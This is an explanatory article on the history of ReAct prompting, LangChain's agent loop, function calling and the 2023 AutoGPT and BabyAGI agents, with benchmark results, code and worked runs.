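# LangChain, ReAct and the boom in language-model agents of 2023

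## ReAct: a language model that alternates reasoning and action

ReAct is a method in which a language model carries out a task by alternating between written reasoning and actions, such as looking something up on Wikipedia. Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *ReAct* in October 2022. That same month, the programmer Harrison Chase released LangChain, an open-source library that later let programmers use the method in a few lines of code. Both were prominent in the 2023 boom in agents, systems in which a language model chooses the next step.

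A language model is a program trained to continue text. Its input, called the prompt, may include instructions, worked examples and a record of what has happened so far. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at one time. On its own, the model can only produce text, so for anything else it needs a tool, a function outside the model such as a search engine or a calculator. When the model's output calls for a tool, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the prompt.

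By 2022 researchers knew that language models do better on many problems when they write out their working. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google called this chain-of-thought prompting. The examples in the prompt include intermediate steps, and the model then produces similar steps for a new question before it answers. Because the model generates every step itself, nothing in the procedure checks a wrong date, and later steps build on the mistake. Other groups had used language models to choose actions. OpenAI's WebGPT, for instance, browsed the web to answer questions, but it did not reason explicitly between actions. Yao and colleagues combined the two approaches in ReAct.

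### Thoughts as actions

At each step t, an ordinary agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and picks an action aₜ from a set A of permitted actions. It bases the choice on the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of its observations and actions so far. ReAct expands the set of actions to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text. An action from L is a thought. A thought doesn't affect the environment, so it returns no observation, but it is added to the context on which later choices depend. This helps when the right action follows from the context only after some reasoning, because the thought records the result of that reasoning.

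L is unlimited, so an agent starting from nothing would have little hope of learning which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used a model that already had a good command of language, Google's PaLM-540B (540 billion parameters), without training it further. They gave it a prompt with one to six examples in which people had written down their thoughts alongside their actions.

For question answering, the model had three actions. It could use search[entity] to get the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if the page didn't exist. It could use lookup[string] to get the next sentence containing that string on the page, like Ctrl+F in a browser, and finish[answer] to end the task. The search was deliberately much weaker than the best available at the time, so that the model would have to find information by reasoning about where to look.

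One of the hand-written examples answers a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages. The question is about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find the area's elevation. The action search[Colorado orogeny] returns a sentence that doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the next thought is to look that up. The action lookup[eastern sector] then shows that the sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name covers two distinct regions, and the next thought is to use the one in the United States. That page gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] ends the run. On a new question, the model produces the thought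 and the action, the software fetches the observation and adds it to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

### What the experiments found

To see which parts of the method mattered, Yao and colleagues deleted pieces of the same example prompts. Removing the actions and observations left chain of thought, and removing the thoughts left a method they called Act. They also tried self-consistency, sampling 21 chains of thought and taking the majority answer. Besides HotpotQA, they used FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither.

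| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back on self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On its own, ReAct scored slightly below chain of thought on HotpotQA and above it on FEVER. It beat Act by only about two points on each dataset. The best scores came from combining ReAct with self-consistency. One combination started with ReAct and switched to self-consistency if there was no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The other started with self-consistency and switched to ReAct when fewer than half of the sampled chains agreed. Systems trained specifically for these datasets still scored much higher, at 67.5 on HotpotQA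 and 89.5 on FEVER.

ReAct's failures partly explain the HotpotQA result. Yao and colleagues took 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method and labelled them by hand. Of ReAct's wrong answers, 47% came from faulty reasoning, a category that includes runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. None came from invented facts or reasoning, compared with 56% for chain of thought. Some of ReAct's correct answers did rest on something made up, but only 6%, compared with 14% for chain of thought. Access to Wikipedia made ReAct more accurate about facts, but the rigid alternation of steps seems to have weakened its reasoning somewhat.

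The larger gains came in interactive tasks. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with goals such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp. The model could write a thought at any step but did not have to. The best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of 134 unseen games, compared with 45% for the best Act prompt and 37% for BUTLER, an agent trained by imitation on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task. The average over the six ReAct prompts, 57%, is probably a fairer measure, though even the worst of them, at 48%, beat BUTLER and the best Act prompt. WebShop is a mock shopping site with 1.18 million products, where success means buying an item that meets every requirement. With one example in the prompt, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for Act, 29.1% for an agent trained by imitation, and 28.7% for one trained with both imitation and reinforcement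 learning. Human experts reached 59.6%.

Smaller models could not learn ReAct from examples in the prompt. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, it was the worst of the four basic prompting methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning (further training) on 3,000 successful runs, it became the best, and the 62-billion-parameter model then beat every prompting method on the full-sized PaLM. AI companies later also trained their models to use tools.

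### Do the thoughts deserve the credit?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted it in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They took the original ALFWorld prompts, changed one aspect of the examples at a time, and tested the altered prompts on newer models.

One alteration gathered all the thoughts in each example into a single block at the start, before any action. This should have lowered scores if the benefit came from interleaving thoughts with actions, but GPT-4's score rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, and two versions of GPT-3.5 gained nearly as much. The score of Claude Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, fell from 56.6% to 50%. Verma and colleagues ran GPT-4 and Opus on only 60 games to save money, so GPT-4's gain amounts to twelve games and Opus's fall to four. Another alteration replaced the thoughts with generic encouragement unrelated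 to the task. GPT-4's score rose to 36.6% and Opus's fell to 30%.

Every model did worse when the examples in its prompt didn't match the task. The original prompts always gave two examples of the same type as the task, so a model about to heat something saw two cases of heating. When both examples came from a different type of task, GPT-4 won no games and the other models won between 1.6% and 6.6%, although most of the household moves are the same in every task. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating a close match in the prompt and doing little reasoning of their own.

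The later, published version added the comparison with Act. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) found that GPT-4 won 70.0% of games with no thoughts in the prompt and 26.7% with them. Opus again did better with thoughts, winning 56.6% of games compared with 43.3% without them.

For the GPT models, this is strong evidence that interleaved thoughts were not what made the ALFWorld prompts work. For Opus, the thoughts do seem to have helped, and the result with the empty formula suggests that their content mattered too. The experiments did not test the loop itself, since in every variant the model still acted, saw the result and acted again. Moving the thoughts to the front also works only if advice given at the outset stays valid, and Bhambri and colleagues note that this is possible only because ALFWorld does not change dynamically. They did not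 rerun HotpotQA or FEVER, where the case for ReAct rests on fetching facts. They did try WebShop, where every model stayed in single digits with every prompt, including Act. Scores that low are weak evidence about thoughts, but it is awkward for ReAct that they fell so far short of the original 40%. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that their randomly drawn shopping requests had less in common with the example in the prompt.

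### Reasoning between tool calls in newer models

All of these models are now old, and newer ones are often trained both to reason and to use tools. Results have been mixed on whether reasoning between tool calls helps them.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison between ReAct and Act. The researchers gave five models a "think" tool, which, like a thought in ReAct, adds text to the model's context and changes nothing outside it. They forced the models to use it before every step of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-5's success rate fell from 74.8% to 69.6% in a retail setting and from 50.7% to 42.0% in an airline one, but rose from 24.9% to 28.7% on phone tasks. The other four models' results were about as uneven. Li and colleagues attribute part of the decline to agents not telling customers things they needed to know. In one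 case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the shop's system could cancel only the whole order. The agent without the tool explained this, and the customer dropped the request. The agent that had to think first left the restriction out of its reply, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

Built-in thinking fares a little better. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with thinking on and off, on 200 tool-use tasks with strict rules about things like the number of calls. Seven models did better with thinking on, by between a fraction of a percentage point and nearly five points. GPT-5.2, the best of them, completed 18.2% of the tasks without breaking a rule with thinking on, and 16.0% with it off. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 15.5% to 14.8%, which is within the variation between runs, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 10.7% to 7.7%. Ye and colleagues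 attribute both declines to overthinking, in which the models rewrote values that the prompt had already specified.

The evidence is clearer for keeping a model's thoughts in the context after it has written them. The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) tested its M2 model with and without its earlier reasoning in the context. Keeping the reasoning raised the score from 64 to 87 on Tau², a customer-service benchmark, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, which tests web research. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the score rose only from 67.2 to 69.4. MiniMax designed M2 around this pattern, so other models may well gain less. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a benefit of about 2 to 5% for Qwen3 models on multi-turn tool calls. MiniMax calls the pattern interleaved thinking. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) defines it as a repeating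 sequence of reasoning, action and observation in which each piece of reasoning depends on the whole history, which is almost identical to ReAct's question-answering format.

A model needs fewer new thoughts if its old ones stay useful. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs, removed the thoughts one by one, and measured how far the probability of the later actions fell. If the probability barely changed, the thought was dispensable. They then trained a small Qwen model on that signal. Across four benchmarks, it used 32% to 80% less reasoning text than the same model with standard training, with comparable success. Agents therefore don't seem to need a thought before every action, and the original ALFWorld prompts, with their occasional thoughts, were perhaps closer to the right amount than the HotpotQA prompts.

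### Three things called ReAct

The name ReAct has stayed in use longer than the original prompts. Cheng and colleagues label GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 "ReAct-style" agents in their comparison, and the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats ReAct as the canonical control loop for tool use by prompting. In September 2024, on the Latent Space podcast episode *Language Agents*, Chase suggested to Yao three things that people might mean by ReAct: the specific prompting strategy, the general idea of thinking and then acting, or the even broader idea of taking actions in a loop. Chase thought the prompting strategy had mostly fallen out of use now that models could call tools directly, and didn't know whether to call what was left ReAct.

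The experiments of Verma and colleagues mainly concern ReAct's prompt format, and those of Li and colleagues mainly concern thinking before acting. The third element, acting in a loop, is older than ReAct. The 2022 ReAct paper describes Inner Monologue, a robot-planning system published a few months earlier, as the first closed loop of this kind that its authors knew of.

Yao's account, on the same episode, begins with text adventure games. Programs that played them usually learned by trial and error over millions of steps without understanding the words, whereas a person who reads that there is a monster in the room thinks about where to find a sword. Around November 2021, Yao tried letting a language model think this way, but it did not work very well because the games were too hard. During an internship at Google, Yao applied the idea to Wikipedia questions and simpler games such as ALFWorld,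 where it worked.

When asked whether anyone still used ReAct, Yao said people used it more implicitly than explicitly. Yao named two ideas that were new in 2022. The first was that a single general method could handle many different environments, which Yao conceded now seemed trivial. The second was combining inner reasoning with tool use. Yao still considered this non-trivial because tool calling did not include such reasoning by default, and said the combination mattered most when a tool was unlike anything in the model's training.

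## How LangChain turned ReAct into a few lines of code

LangChain began as a side project. In August and September 2022, Chase was preparing to leave the machine-learning company Robust Intelligence and was going to meetups about generative AI. Chase recalled in *The Point of LangChain*, a 2023 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that few people there were programming with language models, but those who were kept building similar things. Chase put the common parts into a library and released it in late October. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) remembers it as a single Python package of perhaps 800 lines.

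The first release included three ready-made applications, all based on other people's work. NatBot was Nat Friedman's program for letting a model operate a web browser. LLM Math handed arithmetic to ordinary code, because GPT-3 was bad at it. Self-ask was a research method in which the model asks itself follow-up questions and gets the answers from a search engine. LangChain's project description, *Building applications with LLMs through composability*, called the library "largely inspired by a few projects seen on Twitter".

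The code repository, *LangChain* (Chase, 2022), has its first entry on 24 October and the addition of ReAct on 26 October. ReAct was then a chain, LangChain's name for a sequence of steps that the programmer fixes in advance. Chase added agents on 22 November in *(WIP) agents (#171)*, which rewrote ReAct and self-ask to share a single loop. In 2024, Chase said on Latent Space that people had been trying to get models to call outside services more reliably, and that ReAct was appealing because it was so simple and general.

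ChatGPT came out a week after the agents did, and interest in the library grew quickly. Chase says he and Ankush Gola started a company around it in February 2023, although Latent Space reports that it was incorporated in January.

### The parts and the loop

An example that Chase gave on Latent Space, a program that answers questions from a database, shows the difference between a chain and an agent. A chain writes a query, runs it and summarises the result, always in that order. This goes wrong if the user only says "hi", or if the query contains a syntax error. In an agent, these abilities are separate tools and the model chooses among them, so it can skip the database or try a second query. But an agent is slower, more expensive and harder to control. Chase advised most people to start with a chain and give the model more freedom only where the chain kept failing.

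A tool in the November code had a name, a function and, for some agents, a description. The function took text and returned text, so almost anything could be a tool, including another chain with its own calls to a model. In one early demonstration, the agent had a music database as a tool. The agent passed the tool a question in English, and a chain inside the tool turned it into a database query.

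Setting up an agent with a search engine and a calculator took about four lines, leaving aside the lines that import the library. This is a lightly adapted version of the code in LangChain's *Getting Started*:

```
model = OpenAI(temperature=0)
tools = load_tools(["serpapi", "llm-math"], llm=model)
agent = initialize_agent(tools, model, agent="zero-shot-react-description")
agent.run(question)
```

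The first line selects an OpenAI model and sets it to vary its answers as little as possible. The second loads a Google search service and the calculator. The third chooses a type of agent, and the fourth starts this loop:

1. The software builds a prompt from the instructions, the tool descriptions, the question and the record of earlier steps.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which writes a thought and then names a tool and an input for it.
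3. It parses this text, meaning that it searches the text for the tool's name and the input.
4. If the model has given a final answer, the loop ends and the software returns the answer.
5. Otherwise, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the record as an observation, writes "Thought:" after it, and goes back to the first step.

A model trained to continue text would, if not stopped, keep writing after its own request and invent the observation too. To prevent this, LangChain had the model's provider cut off the output as soon as the model began a line with "Observation:", then filled in the real result.

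In the first version, the loop was part of the agent and had no step limit. LangChain later moved the loop into a separate class, AgentExecutor, which also handled time limits and other controls. Latent Space described AgentExecutor as "basically the while loop". After this change, the agent only decided the next step.

An agent's record of thoughts and observations lasted for a single run, so without memory it would start each new question with no knowledge of the last one. LangChain provided memory as a separate component, with classes that kept information between runs, in the simplest case by saving the conversation and pasting it into the next prompt.

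### A prompt with no solved examples

The agent type in the code above, "zero-shot-react-description", was the default. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no solved examples. The prompt, which LangChain reproduces in its reference documentation, begins with an instruction to answer as best the model can and a list of the tools with their descriptions. It then sets out a template of labelled lines: Question, Thought, Action, Action Input, Observation and Final Answer. Each label has a short explanation, such as "you should always think about what to do" for Thought and an instruction to choose from the list of tool names for Action. A note says that the middle lines can repeat. The prompt ends with the user's question and then "Thought:" for the model to continue.

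LangChain's default prompt departed from the ReAct paper, whose prompts relied on worked examples. LangChain relied instead on the model to follow instructions and on the programmer to describe the tools well. This made the agent much more convenient, because a programmer could add a tool by writing a sentence about it instead of writing out sample runs. But the paper's scores are little evidence of how well LangChain's default agent worked, since Yao and colleagues never tested a prompt like this one. The prompt also lacked the closely matched examples that Verma and colleagues later found so important.

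The default agent was not purely ReAct, either. Its source code, in LangChain's reference pages, begins with a description of it as an attempt to implement MRKL, a May 2022 design for connecting a language model to outside modules, but in the documentation LangChain described it as using the ReAct framework. LangChain also had a more faithful copy of the paper's Wikipedia agent, called "react-docstore". It kept the solved examples and, according to its code, accepted exactly two tools, which had to be named Search and Lookup.

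### Olivia Wilde's boyfriend

LangChain's standard demonstration asked who the actor Olivia Wilde's boyfriend was, and what his current age was raised to the power 0.23. The question is silly, but it needs two facts that the model might not have and a calculation that it would probably get wrong. A run from mid-2023 went as follows, with the text shortened:

| Model call | Thought | Action | Observation |
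|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the boyfriend, then use a calculator on his age | Search: "Olivia Wilde boyfriend" | Wilde and Jason Sudeikis split up in November 2020; Wilde began dating Harry Styles in January 2021 |
| 2 | Search for Styles's current age | Search: "Harry Styles age" | 29 years |
| 3 | Calculate 29 raised to the power 0.23 | Calculator: 29^0.23 | 2.169459462491557 |
| 4 | The final answer is now known | Final answer: 2.169459462491557 | – |

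The agent called the model four times, and its calculator made a fifth call. The calculator, LLM Math, used a model to turn the calculation into a line of Python, then ran it. A December 2022 log in *Refine Olivia Wilde's boyfriend example prompt to work better (#248)* (Leibrand, 2022) shows the model writing `math.pow(27, 0.23)` for an age of 27.

The demonstration question was originally a single sentence asking for the age of Wilde's boyfriend raised to the power 0.23. The agent kept going straight to the calculator without looking up the age, so Leibrand split the question in two, which worked better.

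The loop let the model use fresh information but had no step for judging whether that information was right, so the answer also depended on what the search engine returned. In one version of LangChain's *Agents* documentation, the search returned Jason Sudeikis, whose relationship with Wilde had ended in 2020, and the agent used his age, 47, to get 2.42. In the run above, the search result included the start of Wilde's relationship with Styles but not whether they were still together, and the agent didn't check. In spring 2023, a LangChain contributor changed the question in the getting-started guide because the agent was getting it wrong.

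### Why use grew in March 2023

A loop like this is expensive because every call sends the whole record again, and OpenAI charges by the token (a word or part of a word). If the initial prompt has P tokens and each step adds s more, a run of n calls sends nP + s·n(n − 1)/2 tokens. With a prompt of 300 tokens and steps of 100, four calls send 1,800 tokens, six times as many as the first call alone. Long runs are especially expensive because the second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

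In March 2023, OpenAI let programmers use the model behind ChatGPT in their own software, at about a tenth of the price of GPT-3. Matt Webb (2023), in *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, argued that the lower price mattered more because it made loops affordable than because it saved money. LangChain also grew because it made chatbots easier to build. Before March, OpenAI had no chat interface, so anyone building a chatbot had to paste the earlier messages into each prompt. LangChain did this automatically, which Latent Space calls a huge driver of its use.

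Webb's post describes trying the method that month and finding that it simply worked. Assuming that something complicated must be behind it, Webb spent half a day reading LangChain's source code and the ReAct paper's own code, and found only a prompt of a few dozen lines demonstrating the loop. Willison (2023), in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, then built the loop without LangChain, and Webb remarked on how little code it took. The library's value therefore lay mostly in convenience and in its many ready-made connections to models, databases and other services.

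Webb's favourite example was a program by Geoffrey Litt that answered questions about basketball. Litt needed about ten lines to connect LangChain to Statmuse, a sports statistics service. When the agent searched Statmuse for the best player, it got back a message that questioned what "best" meant and suggested something based on facts. The software passed this to the model as an observation, and the model then queried the highest scorer instead. Litt had written no code to handle that error, whereas a chain would have needed a step for it.

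In April 2023, LangChain announced a $10 million seed round from the investment firm Benchmark, and Latent Space reported a rumoured $20–25 million from Sequoia soon after. According to IBM's *What is LangChain?*, LangChain was the fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub as of June. Around September it had more than 60,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks and so measure interest better than use. The company had only ten or eleven people at the time, and Chase estimated that the project had between 2,000 and 3,000 open issues, which are bug reports and requests from users.

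### A month on a recipe chatbot

By July, developers were complaining in public. Latent Space lists several well-known critics, including Max Woolf, who had tried to build a recipe chatbot with LangChain for BuzzFeed's food brand, Tasty. The chatbot was supposed to retrieve suitable recipes from a vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning, and talk about them. LangChain's demonstrations ran but broke whenever Woolf adapted them. After a month, Woolf's team went back to a simpler ReAct loop without LangChain, and the chatbot's conversations were immediately better and more accurate.

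Woolf published a small reconstruction of the problem, using 1,000 recipes and a LangChain agent with memory. Woolf used the system prompt, which holds a chat model's standing instructions, to tell the bot to talk like a whimsical television chef and give the ID of every recipe it mentioned. The agent raised no error, but the instructions had no effect, and it greeted the user in ChatGPT's usual bland style. The setting that made a system prompt work was documented on a different page, which LangChain had added only a month before.

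With that setting, the model replied in the chef's voice, but the program crashed. LangChain's hidden instructions required the model to write everything as JSON, a strict format for structured data, and the parser could not read its plain-text welcome. Without the system prompt, the agent found three recipes but left out their IDs, which the real app needed to show photographs and links.

This is only one developer's experience, and Woolf later released a competing package. But giving a chatbot a personality is a common goal, and the crash resulted from the way LangChain read the model's output. Chase's original parser looked for "Action:" and "Action Input:" on the last two lines, and if either was missing it stopped with an error message that "something has gone terribly wrong". A note in a later version of LangChain warned programmers that any custom prompt had to produce text in the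 pattern the parser expected. By the time Woolf was writing, the documentation had a page on handling parsing errors. The loop that replaced LangChain at BuzzFeed also used ReAct, so the problem was how LangChain had implemented the method.

Chase's first response, on Latent Space that year, was conciliatory. Chase said that anyone who only wanted to call a model should call it directly, and that LangChain was for people combining several parts or wanting to switch between models. Chase also largely accepted a popular Hacker News comment that connecting the parts was about 5% of the work and getting the prompts and data right was the rest.

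In his reply of October 2025, Chase divides the complaints of summer 2023 into two groups. Some were about faults that the company could fix: updates that broke existing programs, hidden prompts, a bloated package, conflicts with other software and outdated documentation. The others were demands for more control, which were harder to meet. LangChain had traded power for ease of use, and the high-level commands that helped people start got in their way when they tried to customise a program for real customers. The company responded to these demands with a separate library, LangGraph, released in early 2024.

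Woolf's case contains both. Better documentation and a visible prompt would have explained why the chef's voice first went missing and then caused a crash. But getting recipe IDs out of the agent along with its text required changing how the steps fitted together, which the four-line version was designed to hide. Woolf thought most of the problems were too basic to fix without breaking existing users' programs. Chase eventually came close to agreeing, since the redesigned LangChain 1.0 of October 2025 required what Chase called "massive breaking changes".

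### Function calling

A remedy for the parsing errors already existed when Woolf's critique appeared. In June 2023, OpenAI had introduced function calling, now mostly called tool calling. The programmer sends the model a list of functions, with each one's name, description and inputs. OpenAI had trained its models to respond with a function's name and inputs in a separate structured field when that function would help. The software reads that field, runs the function and sends the result back to the model.

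Function calling keeps the same loop, but the software no longer has to search the model's prose for an instruction. If the field for tool requests is empty, the model's text is its reply to the user. A greeting from a whimsical chef would cause no error, because the text is separate from any tool request. Early function calling could still go wrong. When a host on Latent Space objected that it wasn't even reliable, Chase said only that it was "not terrible", but still considered it the best way to get structured output from a model. Chase had expected the ability to take much longer to arrive. LangChain supported it within about a day, and its own parsers became less important.

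LangChain's old prompt had the model write a thought before each action, but function calling did not include this step. In the 2024 conversation on Latent Space, Chase recalled that OpenAI had suggested restoring it by adding a "thought" field before the function's real inputs, so that the model fills it in first.

Many programmers soon no longer needed the text format. *Implementing the ReAct LLM Agent pattern*, a tutorial from January 2024, builds a traditional loop with labelled thoughts and actions, then shows that tool calling does the same job with simpler code. LangChain also moved away from the text format. It marked its "zero-shot-react-description" class as deprecated, meaning due for removal, from version 0.1.0, and built version 1.0 around tool calling. A later text-based ReAct agent is still available in langchain-classic, a package for old code, but LangChain's current documentation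 warns that the agent is "not well-suited for production applications" and directs programmers to a newer function, `create_agent`.

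## AutoGPT, BabyAGI and LangChain's versions of them

In spring 2023, two new programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, used the agent loop for much larger jobs. LangChain agents of the time usually answered one question in a few steps, while an autonomous agent received a broad goal, worked out its own tasks and might run for dozens of steps or more. Sequoia Capital, an investor in LangChain, illustrated the difference with restaurants. A language model alone can list the best restaurants in a city. An agent can find the highest-rated one with a free table and book it. An autonomous agent would find the one that best fits the user's schedule and tastes, then book it for the user and a friend.

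Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, released AutoGPT on 30 March. Its first demonstration was an AI meant to run businesses and increase the user's net worth. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI on 2 April. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima had seen people treat ChatGPT as a start-up co-founder and wanted to automate the whole company. A friend came up with the name, a joke about artificial general intelligence. Nakajima then realised the program was better at working through tasks than at founding companies.

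### AutoGPT: one command at a time

The user gives AutoGPT a name, a role and up to five goals. The program then runs this loop:

1. The software builds a prompt from the goals, a list of commands, the recent messages and any relevant memories.
2. The model writes its thoughts and chooses one command, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code.
3. The user approves the command, unless AutoGPT is in its "continuous" mode.
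4. The software runs the command, adds the result to the messages and saves the step to memory.
5. The loop starts again, unless the model has chosen the command "finish".

In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Chen describes this as a modified ReAct loop. The thoughts are more elaborate than ReAct's, with separate fields for reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and a summary for the user. Chen also describes a second call to the model to evaluate the proposed action.

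AutoGPT's memory was a bigger change. LangChain's agents sent the full record of a run with every call, and on a long run that record would outgrow the context window. AutoGPT instead saved its steps in a vector store and retrieved those most similar to what it was currently doing. With a cap on the size of the prompt, the cost of a run grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of with its square. Runs were still expensive. GPT-4 cost at least three cents per 1,000 tokens of input, so fifty steps with prompts of 3,000 tokens cost at least $4.50 for input alone. And when an agent retrieves only some of its past steps, its prompt can leave out what it has already tried, which developers thought was one reason AutoGPT got stuck in loops.

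### BabyAGI and the San Francisco weather

BabyAGI was much smaller, and its first version had 105 lines of working code, according to its project description, *babyagi*. The program keeps a list of tasks and repeats four steps: it takes the first task, has the model carry it out, stores the result in a vector store, and has the model add new tasks and reorder the list. Unlike AutoGPT's model, which picks only its next action, BabyAGI's model plans a series of tasks and revises the plan after each one.

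In *Agents 4 18*, Behal and Chase recorded a run of LangChain's version with the goal "Write a weather report for SF today". They gave it a search engine and a tool for writing to-do lists, and stopped it after three cycles.

| Cycle | Task | Result | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Nine steps, from researching the weather to submitting the report | 8 |
| 2 | Gather data on precipitation, cloud cover and other conditions | A two-sentence report: 46°F and partly cloudy, and expected to stay partly cloudy | 19 |
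| 3 | Format the report for readability | Advice to use headings, short sentences and a table of contents | – |

By the end of the second cycle, the program more or less had its weather report, although the search result gave only the current conditions and the model had made up the forecast. The loop has no step for checking whether the goal has been met, so the program carried on, with plans to research historical weather patterns, publish the report online and monitor it for accuracy.

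The list grew because each cycle removes one task and adds as many as the model proposes, so n new tasks change its length by n − 1. The prompt for reordering the list also includes an instruction not to remove any tasks. The list therefore runs out only if the model usually proposes fewer than one new task per cycle.

The third result is useless for a different reason. The code gives the model the names of earlier tasks but not their results, so the model didn't have the report it was supposed to format and gave general advice about formatting instead.

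### What LangChain copied and changed

AutoGPT and BabyAGI both began outside LangChain. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, written that April, says that they were developed independently and that neither used LangChain, although BabyAGI had added the library and then removed it. When Kahn writes that "AutoGPTs" connect GPT-4 to LangChain, he uses the word for a whole category of programs, including later versions by other developers. In a note dated 5 April, Nakajima mentioned combining BabyAGI with LangChain as one possible extension of a simple core. Konwinski (2023), in *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*, also lists AutoGPT, BabyAGI and LangChain's agents as separate projects. The two programmers may still have picked up ideas from LangChain, which Sequoia credits with popularising agents before either program appeared.

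LangChain's borrowing from AutoGPT and BabyAGI is easier to document than any borrowing in the other direction. By 18 April, LangChain had rebuilt parts of both programs in its experimental module. LangChain says it copied their prompts and loops and made them work with its own connections to models, vector stores and tools. A programmer could therefore swap GPT-4 for another model, or one vector store for another, without rewriting the agent. AutoGPT came with a standard set of commands, whereas in LangChain's version the programmer chose the tools.

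This made more difference to BabyAGI, because in Nakajima's original the model could only respond to each task with text. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to the JavaScript version, warns that without tools the program makes a list of tasks but gets no concrete results. In the weather run, a standard LangChain agent carried out each task, so a ReAct loop ran inside BabyAGI's loop.

LangChain's version of AutoGPT was rough, and Chen calls it partial. It counted its steps but never used the count to stop. It handled one common failure, invalid JSON from the model, better than LangChain's own early agents did, because it sent an error message back to the model instead of crashing. But its code for fitting everything into the prompt mistakenly measured the retrieved memories in characters and everything else in tokens, which are usually several characters long. A few hundred words of old memories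 could therefore leave no room for the recent messages.

In May, LangChain released an agent based partly on BabyAGI. In the design described in LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023), one model call writes a list of steps, and a ReAct-style agent then carries them out in order. LangChain had noticed that its ordinary agents sometimes lost track of their original objective after several steps, and hoped that a written plan would prevent this. The planner and the executor could also be different models, with a smaller and cheaper one doing the routine work.

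LangChain borrowed the separation of planning from execution but left out BabyAGI's constant replanning. The first version made one plan at the start and never changed it. This kept the task list from growing forever, but the agent could not revise later steps when an earlier one failed. LangChain planned to add revision later, and admitted that the improvements were "largely theoretical, or at the very least not benchmarked".

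### A hundred thousand stars

AutoGPT became popular within weeks. Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023) lists it with 2,104 GitHub stars on 2 April, 1,509 of them new. It was the top trending project on GitHub the next day and had more than 33,000 stars by 12 April, according to Know Your Meme. It passed 100,000 on 21 April, which Sequoia notes was more than the programming language Go had. BabyAGI had about 12,000. LangChain, although five months older than AutoGPT, still had far fewer than 100,000 that September.

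People posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, researching products and writing software. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering". Chen, who also worked at Sequoia, thought some of the demonstrations were impressive but cherry-picked.

People who tried the programs were often disappointed. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tried both that April and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". Chen asked AutoGPT to plan a birthday party for a daughter who likes unicorns. It began by trying to open a file of notes on the girl's preferences, "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist. Chen also found that agents often got stuck when an action had an unexpected result. For example, an agent that got a "403: Unauthorized" error when it tried to read a tweet failed to infer that it might need to log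 in. In Sequoia's own experiments, agents also got stuck, repeating the same task or inventing a step they couldn't get past.

These are anecdotes, but AutoGPT also did badly on a benchmark. *GAIA* (2023), co-written by a member of the AutoGPT project, introduced 466 questions that are easy but tedious for people, such as one that requires finding a study online and looking up its enrolment. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps and one tool, Level 2 roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number. People got 92% right, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins that the researchers chose by hand for each question. AutoGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and chose its own tools, was slow, and the researchers called its results on Level 2, and even on Level 1, disappointing compared with those of GPT-4 without plugins. They suspected that the cause was how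 AutoGPT prompted the model and set its options.

### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because errors add up. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. With 20 steps, that chance is about 36% if p is 95%, and about 82% if p is 99%. With 50 steps, it falls to about 8% and 60%. An agent that seems reliable on a four-step question can therefore fail at most tasks that take many more steps.

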